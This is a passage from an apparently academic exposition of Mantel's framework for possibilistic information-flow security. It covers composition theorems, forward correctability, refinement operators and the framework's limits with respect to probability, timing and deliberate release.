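All the composition theorems rest on one lemma, which gives the conditions for combining traces of the components into a trace of the whole system. Mantel compares combining them to closing a zipper. Johnson and Thayer used such a lemma in 1988 for forward correctability alone, and Mantel generalized it.

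**Lemma.** Suppose the views are properly separated and the composition is well-behaved. Let τ ∈ E*, λ ∈ V*, t₁ ∈ E₁* and t₂ ∈ E₂* be such that, for i = 1 and i = 2,

- (τ|Eᵢ).tᵢ ∈ Trᵢ
- tᵢ|V = λ|Eᵢ
- tᵢ|Cᵢ = ⟨⟩

Then there is a sequence t with τ.t ∈ Tr, t|V = λ and t|C = ⟨⟩.

τ is a past consistent with both components, t₁ and t₂ are the components' separate continuations of it, and λ is the sequence of visible events that the observer should see next. If each component can continue in a way that fits λ and contains no confidential events, so can the whole system. The N-events in the system's continuation may differ from those in t₁ and t₂.

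**Proof when corrections affect only component 2.** In this case M₂ = ∅ and component 2 absorbs the messages in M₁.

1. Combine t₁ with λ. Starting from λ, insert each N₁-event of t₁ directly after the event that precedes it in t₁, or at the front if there is none. This gives a sequence u with u|E₁ = t₁ and u|V = λ.
2. Pass the messages on to component 2. The sequence u|E₂ consists of the visible events of t₂ and messages from M₁. Insert these messages into t₂ from left to right, each directly after the event that precedes it in u|E₂, or at the front. Component 2 absorbs each message, since no confidential events follow that place. The result is a sequence t₂′ with (τ|E₂).t₂′ ∈ Tr₂ and t₂′|(V₂ ∪ C₂) = u|E₂.
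3. Insert the N₂-events of t₂′ into u, each directly after the event that precedes it in t₂′, or at the front. This gives a sequence t with t|E₂ = t₂′ and t|V = λ. Since M₂ = ∅, none of the new events belong to component 1, so t|E₁ = t₁.

The projections of τ.t to E₁ and E₂ are (τ|E₁).t₁ and (τ|E₂).t₂′, which are both possible, so τ.t ∈ Tr. All events of t are in V, N₁ or N₂, and proper separation keeps these sets disjoint from C. Hence t|C = ⟨⟩. ∎

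If M₁ is empty too, step 2 inserts nothing, so the proof also covers the case where corrections affect neither component.

**Sketch when corrections affect both components.** Step 3 no longer works, because the N₂-events that change in step 2 may include messages to component 1. We therefore use induction on the length of λ, handling one visible event at a time. If λ is empty, t = ⟨⟩ works. Otherwise, let v be the first event of λ.

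Suppose v belongs only to component 1. Then t₁ = r₁.⟨v⟩.s₁, where r₁ contains only N₁-events. Component 2 absorbs the messages in r₁, which may change the N₂-events in t₂. Some of these events may be messages to component 1, but they can all occur after v, because component 2 does not take part in v. So we add r₁.⟨v⟩ to τ and apply the induction hypothesis to what remains. The same argument applies if v belongs only to component 2.

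If both components share v, they must reach it together. Let v ∈ ∇₁, and split t₁ as before. Again component 2 absorbs the messages in r₁, and its new continuation has the form r₂.⟨v⟩.s₂, where r₂ contains only N₂-events. The messages in r₂ must reach component 1 before v. With BSIA alone, component 1 might need to send new messages before v in response, as in the example of P and Q. FCIA lets us insert the messages from r₂ one by one before v, with only unshared N₁-events as corrections before v. Both components can then perform v, and the induction continues. If v is only in ∇₂, we exchange the roles of the components. ∎

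FCIA is therefore necessary in this argument only at visible events that both components share. If they share none, ∇₁ and ∇₂ can be empty, and FCIA holds trivially.

Mantel's 2002 paper gives only a proof sketch and offers the detailed proof on request. The incorrect step that Grewe and colleagues found with Isabelle was in this lemma's proof. They do not report which step it was or how they changed it.

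### Theorems for the individual predicates

The theorem for BSD shows how to apply the lemma.

**Theorem.** If the views are properly separated, the composition is well-behaved and both components satisfy BSD, then the composed system satisfies BSD.

*Proof.* Suppose β.⟨c⟩.α ∈ Tr, where c ∈ C and α|C = ⟨⟩. The projection of this trace to Eᵢ is possible in component i. Use BSD for component i to delete, from last to first, all Cᵢ-events that come after β|Eᵢ. This gives a possible trace (β|Eᵢ).tᵢ with tᵢ|Vᵢ = α|Vᵢ and tᵢ|Cᵢ = ⟨⟩. Applying the lemma with τ = β and λ = α|V gives β.α′ ∈ Tr for some α′ with α′|V = α|V and α′|C = ⟨⟩, as BSD requires. ∎

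Bračevac and colleagues prove eleven such theorems. All of them assume proper separation and well-behaved composition.

| For the whole to satisfy | both components must satisfy | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| R | R | – |
| BSD | BSD | – |
| BSI | BSI, BSD | – |
| BSIA | BSIA, BSD | ρ₁ ∪ ρ₂ ⊆ ρ |
| FCD | FCD, BSD | matching parameters; M₁ ∩ Δ₁ = M₂ ∩ Δ₂ = ∅ |
| FCI | FCI, BSD, BSIA | matching parameters; limited replies; component i total in Cᵢ ∩ Υᵢ |
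| FCIA | FCIA, BSD, BSIA | matching parameters; limited replies; ρ₁ ∪ ρ₂ ⊆ ρ; component 1 total in M₂ ∩ Υ₁ ∩ Δ₂, component 2 in M₁ ∩ Υ₂ ∩ Δ₁ |
| SR | SR | N ∩ Eᵢ = Nᵢ |
| SD | SD | N ∩ Eᵢ = Nᵢ |
| SI | SI, SD | N ∩ Eᵢ = Nᵢ |
| SIA | SIA, SD | N ∩ Eᵢ = Nᵢ; ρ₁ ∪ ρ₂ ⊆ ρ |

"Matching parameters" means that ∇ ∩ Eᵢ ⊆ ∇ᵢ and Υ ∩ Eᵢ ⊆ Υᵢ for both components, and that (Δ₁ ∩ N₁) ∪ (Δ₂ ∩ N₂) ⊆ Δ. "Limited replies" means that either M₁ ∩ Δ₁ = ∅ and M₂ ∩ Δ₂ ⊆ Υ₁, or the same conditions hold with 1 and 2 exchanged.

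The composition theorem for BSI also requires BSD, because a message can be confidential for its receiver but an N-event in the whole system. BSI for the whole may then require inserting a confidential event before such a message, whereas BSI for the receiver covers only insertions after it. An example is the earlier system in which v can happen only if the first confidential event was a d. That system satisfied BSI until d moved to N, and connecting it to a component that can send d at any time moves d to N. Both components satisfy BSI and the composition is well-behaved, but the whole fails BSI. The theorem does not apply because the receiver fails BSD. Deleting d from ⟨d.v⟩ leaves ⟨v⟩, which is impossible.

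The FC predicates need BSD or BSIA for a similar reason. If c belongs to one component and v only to the other, the first component's FC predicate does not cover placing c before v, so one has to delete c with BSD or insert it with BSIA.

The condition on ρ ensures that an event admissible in the composed system is also admissible in each component that shares it. The condition always holds for ρ_E, but for ρ_C it requires C₁ ∪ C₂ ⊆ C, so no message may be an N-event for its sender and confidential for its receiver.

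The strict predicates also exclude such messages. If N ∩ E₁ = N₁ and N ∩ E₂ = N₂, a shared event in N would be in both N₁ and N₂, which proper separation forbids. M₁ and M₂ are therefore empty, so the composition is well-behaved.

Mantel does not consider the additional predicates a major obstacle. The theorems most often add BSD, which many of the known security properties already include.

### Why D, I and IA are missing

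The eleven theorems cover every predicate except D, I and IA. Grewe and colleagues do not explain why these three are left out. A likely reason is that they allow corrections before the perturbation. The lemma starts from a past τ that both components share, but under D each component may change its past differently. R also allows corrections anywhere, but because it removes all confidential events, one can apply the lemma with τ = ⟨⟩ and rebuild the entire trace.

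For D, the problem is not just one of proof technique. Consider a sender with

Tr₁ = {⟨⟩, ⟨u⟩, ⟨u.s⟩, ⟨u.s.v⟩, ⟨n⟩, ⟨n.u⟩, ⟨n.u.v⟩}

where u and v are visible, s is confidential and n is an N-event. It satisfies D, since deleting s from ⟨u.s.v⟩ and inserting n before u gives ⟨n.u.v⟩. The receiver has two confidential events, the message n and a secret input d. It always accepts n, but it refuses d once n has arrived. It has no visible events, so it satisfies D as well as BSIA with ρ_E, and the composition is well-behaved.

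The composed system can perform ⟨u.d.s.v⟩. If we delete s, n must occur before u in the sender's trace, but then the receiver cannot perform d. D therefore fails for the composed system, although both components satisfy it.

If M₂ = ∅ and both components satisfy both D and I, the two predicates survive composition together, even though D alone does not. D and I jointly let a component combine any of its possible observations with any sequence of confidential events, in any interleaving. One can therefore choose a trace of component 1 first, including its messages, and then find a trace of component 2 that receives those messages at the right places. Component 2 never needs to send back a message that would change the first choice.

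### Sufficient but not necessary

The conditions guarantee that a predicate survives, but it may also survive without them. Suppose that B accepts n only once, either before or after l:

Tr_B = {⟨⟩, ⟨n⟩, ⟨l⟩, ⟨n.l⟩, ⟨l.n⟩}

B is not total in {n}, so A ∥ B is not well-behaved. But A never sends more than one n, so B accepts every correction that A makes, and BSD holds for A ∥ B. The conditions do not cover this case because they depend only on which messages component 1 might use in corrections, not on how often or when it actually sends them.

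They are also stricter than the lemma's proof requires. The proof inserts only messages from M₁ and M₂, whereas BSIA covers all of a component's confidential events.

A composed system can satisfy a predicate even if one of its components does not. Echo, which prints l only after the secret instruction h, fails BSD. If we connect it to a component that never sends h, the only trace is ⟨⟩, and BSD holds. The composed system may therefore still be secure when one of the conditions fails, but one has to check it directly by unwinding or model checking.

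## Which security properties survive which kinds of composition

One can determine whether composition preserves a property by looking up each of its predicates in the composition theorems and checking whether the composition is well-behaved. The answer depends mostly on whether correcting one component's trace changes the messages it exchanges with another. If the correction inserts or deletes such messages, the other component must have a trace with matching changes.

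Mantel sorts the known results into three classes, depending on whether neither component's corrections can affect the other component (M₁ = M₂ = ∅), only one component's can, or both components' can. The table applies this classification to two components that both have the property in the first column, assuming they agree on whether each shared event is public or secret. The words in brackets give the possible effect of corrections.

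| Property | Product | Relaxed cascade | General composition | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noninference (NF) | yes (none) | yes (none) | yes (none) | There are no N-events to correct with. |
| Separability (SEP) | yes (none) | yes (none) | yes (none) | As for NF |
| Perfect security property (PSP) | yes (none) | yes (none) | yes (none) | As for NF |
| Nondeducibility on outputs (NDO) | yes (none) | yes (none), if no public user input is connected | yes (none), on the same condition | As for NF, but a connected input no longer counts as a user input. |
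| Generalized noninference (GNF) | yes (none) | no (one-way) | no (two-way) | Corrections may need extra messages, which the receiver need not absorb. |
| Interleaving-based GNI (IBGNI) | yes (none) | yes (one-way) | no (two-way) | Components absorb messages, but may have to send new ones in reply. |
| Generalized noninterference (GNI) | yes (none) | yes (one-way) | no (two-way), unless the components share no visible events | Components absorb messages, but may have to reply before a shared visible event. |
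| Forward correctability (FC) | yes (none) | yes (one-way) | yes (two-way) | Components absorb messages without replying before a shared visible event. |
| Weakened forward correctability | yes (none) | yes (one-way) | yes (two-way) | As for FC |

Weakened forward correctability was new in 2002. Most of the other positive results were older, but they came from different papers with different proofs. For example, Guttman and Nadel had shown in 1988 that NDO is composable, and Johnson and Thayer had shown the same for forward correctability.

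### Why unrelated results belong together

McLean organized his results by whether components are connected by product, cascade or feedback. Noninference survives general composition, and generalized noninference survives product, but these two results have little to do with each other in McLean's scheme. Mantel's classification groups them because, in both cases, corrections affect neither component.

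Noninference and generalized noninference are preserved for different reasons. Noninference uses the all-secret view, which leaves N empty, so a component has no events with which to correct a trace, however it is connected. Generalized noninference lets a component correct a trace with its secret outputs, but in a product no other component takes part in those outputs. In both cases, one can choose a suitable trace for each component separately and then merge the two.

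A third route combines a condition on the property with a condition on the connection. Suppose a component with noninference feeds one with generalized noninference in a relaxed cascade. The sender has no N-events. The receiver has some, but it sends nothing back, so its corrections never affect the sender. The composed system therefore satisfies generalized noninference.

To prove that PSP is composable, Zakinthinos and Lee projected a trace to each component, inserted the secret event there and merged the results. This works because the insertion changes nothing else in either component. They assumed input totality throughout, but the theorems for BSD and BSIA give the same result without it. Nondeducibility on strategies and Steve Schneider's "may-NI" are equivalent to noninference in trace-based models, so they are composable too.

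The exception for NDO concerns ρ_UI, the set of confidential events and public user inputs. Murmur satisfies NDO when a public user types l, even though it accepts h only before l. If l is instead connected to a component that can send it once, at any time, the possible traces stay the same, but l is no longer a user input and so is no longer in ρ_UI. The event h then counts as admissible after ⟨l⟩, but the system does not accept it there, so NDO fails.

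### Components with different properties

Two components in a cascade need not have the same security property. The receiver must be able to absorb the sender's messages, and there are several ways to ensure this.

Suppose the sender satisfies generalized noninterference and the receiver satisfies separability and accepts every input at all times. Separability implies PSP, and PSP implies BSI for the secret-inputs view when the receiver always accepts every input, as shown earlier. The receiver can therefore absorb the messages, and the composed system satisfies generalized noninterference. The result also holds if the receiver satisfies only PSP instead of separability.

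If the sender satisfies only generalized noninference, the composed system satisfies generalized noninference with either kind of receiver, or with one that satisfies generalized noninterference. Cascading two components that each satisfy generalized noninference does not always preserve it, although McLean also concluded in 1994 that it does.

An example shows how the cascade can fail:

- The sender accepts a secret input s at any time and can send the secret message n once, at any time. It can print v once, but only after an s or an n.
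- The receiver accepts n at any time. It can print l once, but only if no n has arrived.

The composed system can produce the trace ⟨s.v.l⟩. Without s, the sender can produce v only after n, and then the receiver can't print l after v. An observer who sees v followed by l therefore knows that s happened. The composed system violates generalized noninference, although the sender satisfies the stronger property of generalized noninterference and the receiver satisfies noninference and never refuses a message.

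The order of the components therefore matters. A sender with noninference can safely feed a receiver with generalized noninference, but a receiver with noninference does not help when the sender must insert messages.

Other mixed results follow from the ordering of the properties. If the properties of both components imply a third property, and the composition preserves that property, the composed system has it. For instance, connecting a component with separability to one with PSP yields a system with PSP, whatever the connections. McLean's result that noninference survives feedback with a separable component also follows this way. Zakinthinos and Lee published a systematic treatment of such combinations in 1998.

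### What goes wrong in McCullough's example

McCullough's counterexample has two components that exchange secret messages in both directions and share a public stop signal, which one sends and the other receives. After the signal, each component publicly reports whether it took part in an odd or even number of secret events before the signal. Each satisfies generalized noninterference by itself, because it can offset an extra secret input before the signal by sending one more secret message before the signal, which leaves its report unchanged. Once the components are connected, however, each message between them changes both reports, while an input from outside changes only one. Extra messages cannot make the reports match again, so an observer who sees different reports knows that a secret input has arrived from outside. To prevent this, the component that receives the signal would have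 to be able to accept an extra secret input directly before the signal without sending anything in between. This is an FCI requirement, which generalized noninterference (BSD and BSI) does not include.

The failure occurs only when there is both secret feedback and a shared visible event. If secret messages go in only one direction, so do the effects of corrections, and BSI is enough to handle them. If the components share no visible events, each can delay its replies until after the other's next visible event, so the conditions for a two-way effect require nothing beyond BSI. Composition therefore preserves generalized noninterference when components exchange only secret messages, regardless of the amount of feedback.

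### Weakening forward correctability

Forward correctability solves the problem, but it is stronger than composition requires. Mantel found a weaker property by working backwards from the conditions of the zipping lemma.

The aim is a property that protects secret inputs but not secret outputs, and that every composition preserves. Secret outputs are then N-events, and components may send them in both directions, so the property must meet the conditions for a two-way effect, which require BSI and FCI. Choosing ∇ and Υ as small as possible and Δ as large as possible makes FCI as weak as possible.

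- ∇ limits the visible events before which one inserts something. Only one of the two components has to satisfy FCI at a visible event that they share. Since every shared event is an input of one component, ∇ = I is enough.
- Υ limits the confidential events that one inserts. Messages from another component arrive as inputs, so Υ = I is enough.
- Δ limits the corrections between the inserted event and the visible one. It must not contain messages to the other component. Any output might later become such a message, but an internal event never can, so Δ can contain all the internal events: Δ = E \ (I ∪ O).

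The composition theorems for BSI and FCI also require BSD. *Weakened forward correctability* therefore consists of three predicates for the secret-inputs view: BSD, BSI, and FCI with ∇ = Υ = I and Δ = E \ (I ∪ O). Compared with forward correctability, it drops FCD and relaxes FCI by setting Δ to the set of internal events instead of the empty set.

Composition preserves this property. The composition is well-behaved because of how ∇, Υ and Δ are chosen and because BSI supplies the required totality. The composed system must also satisfy FCI with its own ∇, Υ and Δ. These parameters match as the theorem for FCI requires, because every input of the composed system is an input of some component and internal events stay internal. Bračevac and colleagues do not include this property in their Isabelle library, but its composability follows from theorems that they proved there.

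Two systems show that both changes matter. The first is Gate, the earlier example whose only public input must follow a secret input or an initial secret output. Gate satisfies BSD and BSI but fails forward correctability because it violates FCD. It satisfies FCI, even with an empty Δ, because an additional secret input never blocks the public one.

The relaxed Δ makes a difference for a system that can accept any input or perform an internal step i at any time, except that after a secret input it must perform i before accepting the next public input. Inserting a secret input directly before a public one therefore requires adding an i between them. Forward correctability forbids this correction, but weakened forward correctability allows it.

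### Was forward correctability the weakest?

In 1996, Zakinthinos and Lee claimed that forward correctability is the weakest composable property whose only purpose is to prevent conditions on public inputs. Mantel's property is a counterexample, since it is composable and weaker, and also restricts FCI to public inputs. Mantel adds that their theorem relies on several notions they never formally define, such as a condition "becoming false". This makes it hard to tell exactly which properties the claim was meant to cover.

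The two properties also differ for input-total systems, the kind Zakinthinos and Lee assume. Gate refuses most public inputs, but a small change makes it input total. The modified system accepts secret and public inputs at any time. It can print one public message after the first public input, but only if a secret input or the initial secret output came before that input. If a secret input was the only secret event before the public input and we delete it, the message can remain only if we add the secret output at the start. FCD still does not allow this correction, while BSD, BSI and FCI hold.

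Weakened forward correctability is not the weakest composable property for this view either. Every shared visible event is an output of one component and an input of the other, so the zipping lemma also allows ∇ = O. The sender of a public message, rather than the receiver, then has to absorb extra secret messages before it. This version is composable by the same argument, and neither version implies the other. But all components must satisfy the same version. If the sender satisfies FCI only at its inputs and the receiver only at its outputs, neither covers the message between them.

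Mantel concludes that his property makes forward correctability obsolete, just as forward correctability had made restrictiveness obsolete. This is convincing if the security goal is generalized noninterference and the extra predicates serve only to make it composable. BSD and BSI guarantee generalized noninterference by themselves, so a system still meets the goal without FCD. Dropping FCD also saves the work of proving the unwinding condition fcrf.

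### Components that need no proof

Some components satisfy most predicates without any verification, because they handle no secrets (C = ∅) or have no visible events (V = ∅). If one component of each kind is placed side by side without any connection between them, the resulting system has both secret and visible events, and it satisfies separability. Someone who saw the system only as a black box would have to prove separability, but here it follows from how the system is built. Mantel calls such properties *emergent*.

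Mantel considers connecting an untrusted program, possibly a Trojan horse, to the secret side of a verified system. Under the all-secret view, the program has no visible events, so it automatically satisfies noninference, separability, PSP and NDO. If the verified system has one of these properties, the combined system has it too, provided that for NDO no public user input is connected. Nobody has to inspect the program's code, but something must guarantee that the program cannot take part in visible events.

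For generalized noninterference, the program must also accept every secret input at all times. BSI then holds automatically, and because the program shares no visible events with the rest of the system, even feedback doesn't break the property. The same guarantee holds for forward correctability.

Without totality, the program could cause a leak by refusing messages. The sender from the failed cascade prints v only after the secret input s or the message n. If we connect it to a program that never accepts n, the sender can never send n, so v always reveals that s has happened. This leak occurs even though the program has no visible events of its own.

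Components that handle both secret and visible events still need a proof. Mantel recommends having as few of them as possible, which is good design practice for secure systems and also reduces the amount of verification.

### Networks of more than two components

The composition theorems cover two components at a time. To apply them to a larger system, one can combine two components, treat the result as a single component and add the next. However, this can create feedback even when there was none between any two of the original components.

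In Mantel's example, three components form a ring. Component 1 sends the secret message h₁₂ to component 2, component 2 sends h₂₃ to component 3, and component 3 sends h₃₁ to component 1. Each pair also shares a public event (l₁₂, l₂₃ or l₃₁), and each component has events of its own. All three components satisfy BSD and BSI for the secret-inputs view.

Combining components 1 and 2 causes no problem because secret messages go only from 1 to 2. When component 3 is added, secret messages go both ways, since the pair sends it h₂₃ and receives h₃₁ from it. The theorem for this case requires FCI at the shared public events l₂₃ and l₃₁, but nobody has proved FCI for any of the components.

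It turns out that the pair satisfies FCI anyway. We have to insert h₃₁ directly before one of these events:

- **Before l₂₃.** The message h₃₁ goes to component 1, which takes no part in l₂₃. Component 1 can absorb the message and make all its corrections after l₂₃.
- **Before l₃₁.** Component 1 takes part in l₃₁, so it may have to send h₁₂ first. Component 2 absorbs h₁₂. It takes no part in l₃₁, so it can wait until afterwards to send h₂₃.

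The pair does not have to send h₂₃ to component 3 before the public event in either case. The only message it may need before that event is h₁₂, which is internal to the pair. The pair thus satisfies FCI with ∇ = {l₂₃, l₃₁}, Υ = {h₃₁} and a set Δ that contains h₁₂ but not h₂₃. Component 3 can use an empty ∇, for which FCI holds trivially. The composition is therefore well-behaved, and the whole ring satisfies BSD and BSI.

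Mantel's network theorem generalizes this to any finite number of components.

**Theorem.** Suppose every two components are composable, and every component k satisfies BSD and BSI, with V ∩ Eₖ = Vₖ and C ∩ Eₖ ⊆ Cₖ. If every pair of different components j and k satisfies Nⱼ ∩ Eₖ = ∅ or Nₖ ∩ Eⱼ = ∅, then the composed system satisfies BSD and BSI.

The last condition is that messages between any two components are used for corrections in at most one direction. For the secret-inputs view, this means that no two components send each other secret messages. Public messages may go both ways, and secret messages may travel around a loop of three or more components.

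The proof adds one component k at a time. When k shares a visible event with an earlier component j, k may have to send a message directly before that event. If the message goes to a component other than j, that component takes no part in the visible event and can wait until after it. If the message goes to j, then j sends no secret message back, because only k sends secret messages in this pair. j may send messages to other components, but these messages and the replies to them can also wait until after the visible event. So no new message has to reach k before the visible event.

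In effect, only two components take part in any shared event, so a longer loop always contains one that can wait. Mantel's theorem also lists choices of ∇, Υ and Δ for which the whole network satisfies FCI, although no component has to satisfy FCI beyond the trivial cases. The evidence for this theorem is weaker than for the theorems on two components, because Mantel published only a proof sketch and the Isabelle formalization does not include the theorem.

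### Delay and longer loops

Zakinthinos and Lee had found ways to make feedback safe for generalized noninterference before there was a general explanation. *The composability of non-interference* (1995) gave one of them. Mantel describes it as inserting a delay component into every feedback loop that involves secret events, which holds back each message until after the next public event.

In 1996 they added that generalized noninterference also survives if every feedback path contains at least three components, regardless of how long messages are delayed. Mantel calls this result "astonishing" and points out that it is a special case of his network theorem.

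The components P and Q from the previous section show why the two results are related. After a secret input s, P must send p directly before the shared visible event v, and Q must send q directly before v. They cannot both do this because each takes part in the other's message.

Now let Q send q to a delay component D, which passes it on to P as a new message q′. D accepts q at any time and can deliver q′ whenever it holds an undelivered message. The trace ⟨s.p.q.v⟩ is then possible:

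| Component | Its part of the trace | Why it is possible |
|---|---|---|
| P | ⟨s.p.v⟩ | v comes directly after p. |
| Q | ⟨p.q.v⟩ | v comes directly after q. |
| D | ⟨q⟩ | D can deliver q′ later. |

D has no visible events and accepts every message, so it trivially satisfies BSD and BSI. Adding it turns the loop of two into a loop of three, in which no two components exchange secret messages in both directions. The network theorem then guarantees BSD and BSI for the whole system, and hence generalized noninterference. The theorem needs D only to be able to hold q until after v, whereas the 1995 method requires D to do so in every run.

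## Refinement, probability and other limits of the framework

The composition theorems assume that each component runs exactly as specified. But a specification often leaves choices to the programmer. Suppose a programmer implements Murmur, where Tr = {⟨⟩, ⟨h⟩, ⟨l⟩, ⟨h.l⟩}, and decides to print the message l only after the secret instruction h. This removes the trace ⟨l⟩ and leaves Echo. Echo violates BSD, which Murmur satisfies, so the programmer has introduced a leak while following the specification.

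One system *refines* another if its traces form a subset of the other's. Refinement preserves every property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, but it can violate a closure property by removing traces that the property requires. McLean points out that an implementation can therefore leak even if it adds no channels, because removing a possible output may turn a zero-capacity channel into one that carries information.

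### Refining without losing security

In *Preserving Information Flow Properties under Refinement*, Mantel (2001) uses the unwinding proof of the original system to decide which steps a designer may remove. The main construction is for the perfect security property (PSP), with N empty and an equivalence ~ as the unwinding relation. Every secret step must lead to a state equivalent to the one before it, and equivalent states must allow the same public events, with equivalent results.

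Removing a secret step cannot violate these conditions, because they restrict only the secret steps that exist. (BSI is an exception, because it requires totality in C.) Removing a public event e from a state s is a problem if an equivalent state still allows e. Mantel defines two refinement operators that resolve this in opposite ways. We can call them *remove-more* and *remove-less*:

- Remove-more removes e from s and from every state equivalent to s.
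- Remove-less removes e from s only if the designer has asked to remove it from all equivalent states that allow it.

In Murmur, the initial state is equivalent to the state after h. If the designer asks to remove l from the initial state, remove-more also removes it from the state after h, which leaves {⟨⟩, ⟨h⟩}. Remove-less changes nothing, so neither operator produces Echo.

Mantel's example has two public events, l₁ and l₂, and a secret event h. Each can happen at most once, and they can happen in any order. The designer then decides that l₂ may happen only after l₁ or h. This would leak information, because an observer who sees l₂ before l₁ would know that h had happened. States are equivalent here if they differ only in whether h has happened.

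| Events so far | Designer asks to remove | Remove-more removes | Remove-less removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | l₂ | l₂ | – |
| h | – | l₂ | – |
| l₂ | l₁, h | l₁, h | h |
| h and l₂ | – | l₁ | – |

The requests in the third row apply only to a state that the designer expects to be unreachable. With remove-more, l₂ has to wait for l₁ even if h has happened. With remove-less, l₂ can still come first, so the designer's rule does not take effect. Both resulting systems are secure, but neither is the one the designer asked for.

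Mantel proves that both operators preserve the unwinding conditions, and hence PSP, as well as every safety property. The designer can prove security at any stage of development and then use the operators for the remaining steps.

The operators are also optimal for a single refinement step if the unwinding relation is the smallest possible and the requested removals meet some conditions. In that case, remove-more removes nothing unnecessarily, and remove-less removes as much as it safely can. With a larger relation, more states count as equivalent, so a request affects more of the system. The largest relation is therefore a poor choice for refinement, although it is the natural choice for finding a proof. A refinement step can also change which relation is smallest, and Mantel leaves open how to recompute the smallest relation efficiently.

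If N is not empty, a public step may rely on N-events elsewhere to match it, so the operator must also record these dependencies and remove every step that relied on a removed one. The version of forward correctability that Mantel uses requires the system to accept all inputs, so its operator ignores requests to remove inputs. If there are several observers, securing the system against one can expose it to another. Mantel avoids this by combining the unwinding relations of all observers who see the event.

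Earlier approaches avoided these relations but had other drawbacks. In 1989, Jeremy Jacob proposed refining the system fully and then deleting traces until it was secure. Mantel objects that this process may never end or may leave a useless system. In 1994, Roscoe, Woodcock and Wulf suggested that the public side should behave deterministically. Refinement then cannot create a leak by resolving public choices, because there are none to resolve. But this also rules out common forms of parallelism and many abstract specifications. Research on the problem continues, for example in *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025).

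### Probability

Possibilistic properties can also miss leaks when no traces are removed. Suppose a system accepts h at any time and any number of times, and answers "yes" or "no" at most once. It answers "yes" with probability 0.99 if h has happened and 0.01 otherwise. Both answers are possible whether or not h has happened, so BSD and BSI hold. The system even satisfies separability and the other seven properties in the earlier table.

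Suppose an observer initially considers it equally likely that h has or has not happened before the answer. After a "yes", Bayes' rule gives

P(h | yes) = (0.99 × 0.5) / (0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5) = 0.99

On average, a single answer conveys about 0.92 of the one bit there is to learn. If the system gave two independent answers and both were "yes", the probability of h would rise to about 0.9999. No choice of predicates can detect this, because event systems do not include probabilities.

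Probability also makes the refinement problem harder to avoid. If Murmur prints l without h once in a billion runs, BSD still holds because the trace ⟨l⟩ is possible, but in practice the system behaves like Echo.

A yes-or-no definition can also be too strict. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) gives the example of a password checker, which violates noninterference because its answer shows whether a guess was right. A wrong guess at a random four-digit PIN rules out only one of 10,000 possibilities, which most users would accept. The paper argues for bounding how much information leaks and develops a theory of such quantitative requirements. MAKS has no extension for them.

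### Timing

A trace records the order of events but not the time between them. Suppose Murmur prints l immediately if no instruction has arrived, but takes a second longer after h. An observer who can measure time can tell the two cases apart, even though BSD holds.

One can include time in the model by adding a visible clock tick t:

Tr = {⟨⟩, ⟨l⟩, ⟨h⟩, ⟨h.t⟩, ⟨h.t.l⟩}

BSD now fails because deleting h from ⟨h.t.l⟩ leaves ⟨t.l⟩, which is not a possible trace. The predicates can therefore detect timing leaks if the model includes the clock.

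The composition theorems do not cover components that share a clock. Two components that receive the same tick are not composable, because the tick is an input of both. Sending each component a separate tick would solve this, but the ticks would no longer be simultaneous.

Cassez, van der Meyden and Zhang's *The Complexity of Synchronous Notions of Information Flow Security* instead uses a model in which all agents know the time on a global clock. This model captures timing attacks directly, and the paper studies how hard it is to verify several security definitions in it.

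### Observers and insiders who act

In MAKS, the observer watches a run and draws conclusions. A real attacker may also have a program on the secret side, such as a Trojan horse, that adapts to what it observes.

In a system called Pad, the secret side first sees a random bit, 0 or 1 (event z₀ or z₁). It may then send the instruction h. Finally, the system publicly prints the bit (p₀ or p₁), flipped if h has happened. The complete runs are

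⟨z₀.p₀⟩, ⟨z₀.h.p₁⟩, ⟨z₁.p₁⟩, ⟨z₁.h.p₀⟩

An observer who sees p₁ cannot tell whether h happened. But a Trojan horse that can read the random bit can control which bit the system prints by either sending h or not. It can thus leak one secret bit to the public side in every run.

Under the secret-inputs view, D holds for Pad because we can delete h from ⟨z₀.h.p₁⟩ and change z₀ to z₁, which gives ⟨z₁.p₁⟩. BSD fails because z₀ comes before the deleted event and so cannot be changed. The practical reason for allowing corrections only after the perturbation is that the Trojan horse has already seen z₀ when it decides whether to send h.

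Wittbold and Johnson introduced *nondeducibility on strategies* in 1990 to rule out such attacks. In the trace model of MAKS, let a strategy be a nonempty, prefix-closed set S of sequences of secret events that the secret side allows. The property requires that for every τ ∈ Tr and every strategy S, there is a τ′ ∈ Tr with τ′|L = τ|L and τ′|H ∈ S. A short proof shows that this is equivalent to noninference.

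- If this holds for all strategies, it holds for S = {⟨⟩}, under which no secret events ever happen. Then τ′ = τ|L, so noninference holds.
- If noninference holds, τ|L is a possible trace without secret events. Every strategy contains ⟨⟩, so τ′ = τ|L always works.

The proof assumes that the secret side can refuse all secret events, including outputs, and never has to act by a certain time. If a global clock forces the secret side to make a choice at each tick, the proof no longer applies. Cassez and colleagues therefore treat nondeducibility on inputs and nondeducibility on strategies as separate definitions.

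For deterministic interactive programs, it is enough to consider fixed streams of inputs instead of strategies, as Clark and Hunt prove in *Non-Interference for Deterministic Interactive Programs*. A deterministic program has no equivalent of Pad's random bit for a Trojan horse to react to.

The public side can be active too, by trying an event and noticing that the system refuses it. BSD can miss this, as the earlier example with the N-events m and n showed. Focardi and Gorrieri's *Classification of Security Properties* compares many definitions in a process-algebra framework, where one can use equivalences that take such refusals into account.

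### Deliberate release

BSD requires that the observer can never deduce that a confidential event has happened. But many systems have to release some confidential information. A conference system must eventually tell authors whether their papers were accepted, and an encryption device must send messages that depend on secret ones.

Moving the events from C to N would permit the release, but it would also remove their protection in every other situation. Permitting the release without losing that protection requires a condition on how or when the information may become public.

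An *intransitive policy* specifies the route that information must take. For example, information may flow from a secret user to an encryption device and from there to a public network, but not directly from the user to the network. Suppose r is a secret request, d is the device's processing of it and l is the resulting public message, with Tr = {⟨⟩, ⟨r⟩, ⟨r.d⟩, ⟨r.d.l⟩}. If d is visible and r is confidential, BSD fails because ⟨d.l⟩ is impossible, although the policy allows this flow. A natural repair is to delete a confidential event only if no release event, such as d, comes after it. BSD then holds for this system but still fails for one that can produce l directly from r. Mantel extended the framework to intransitive policies in another 2001 paper.

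It is again unclear which definition is right for nondeterministic systems. Van der Meyden and Zhang propose several for intransitive policies, some of which consider groups of agents who share information outside the system.

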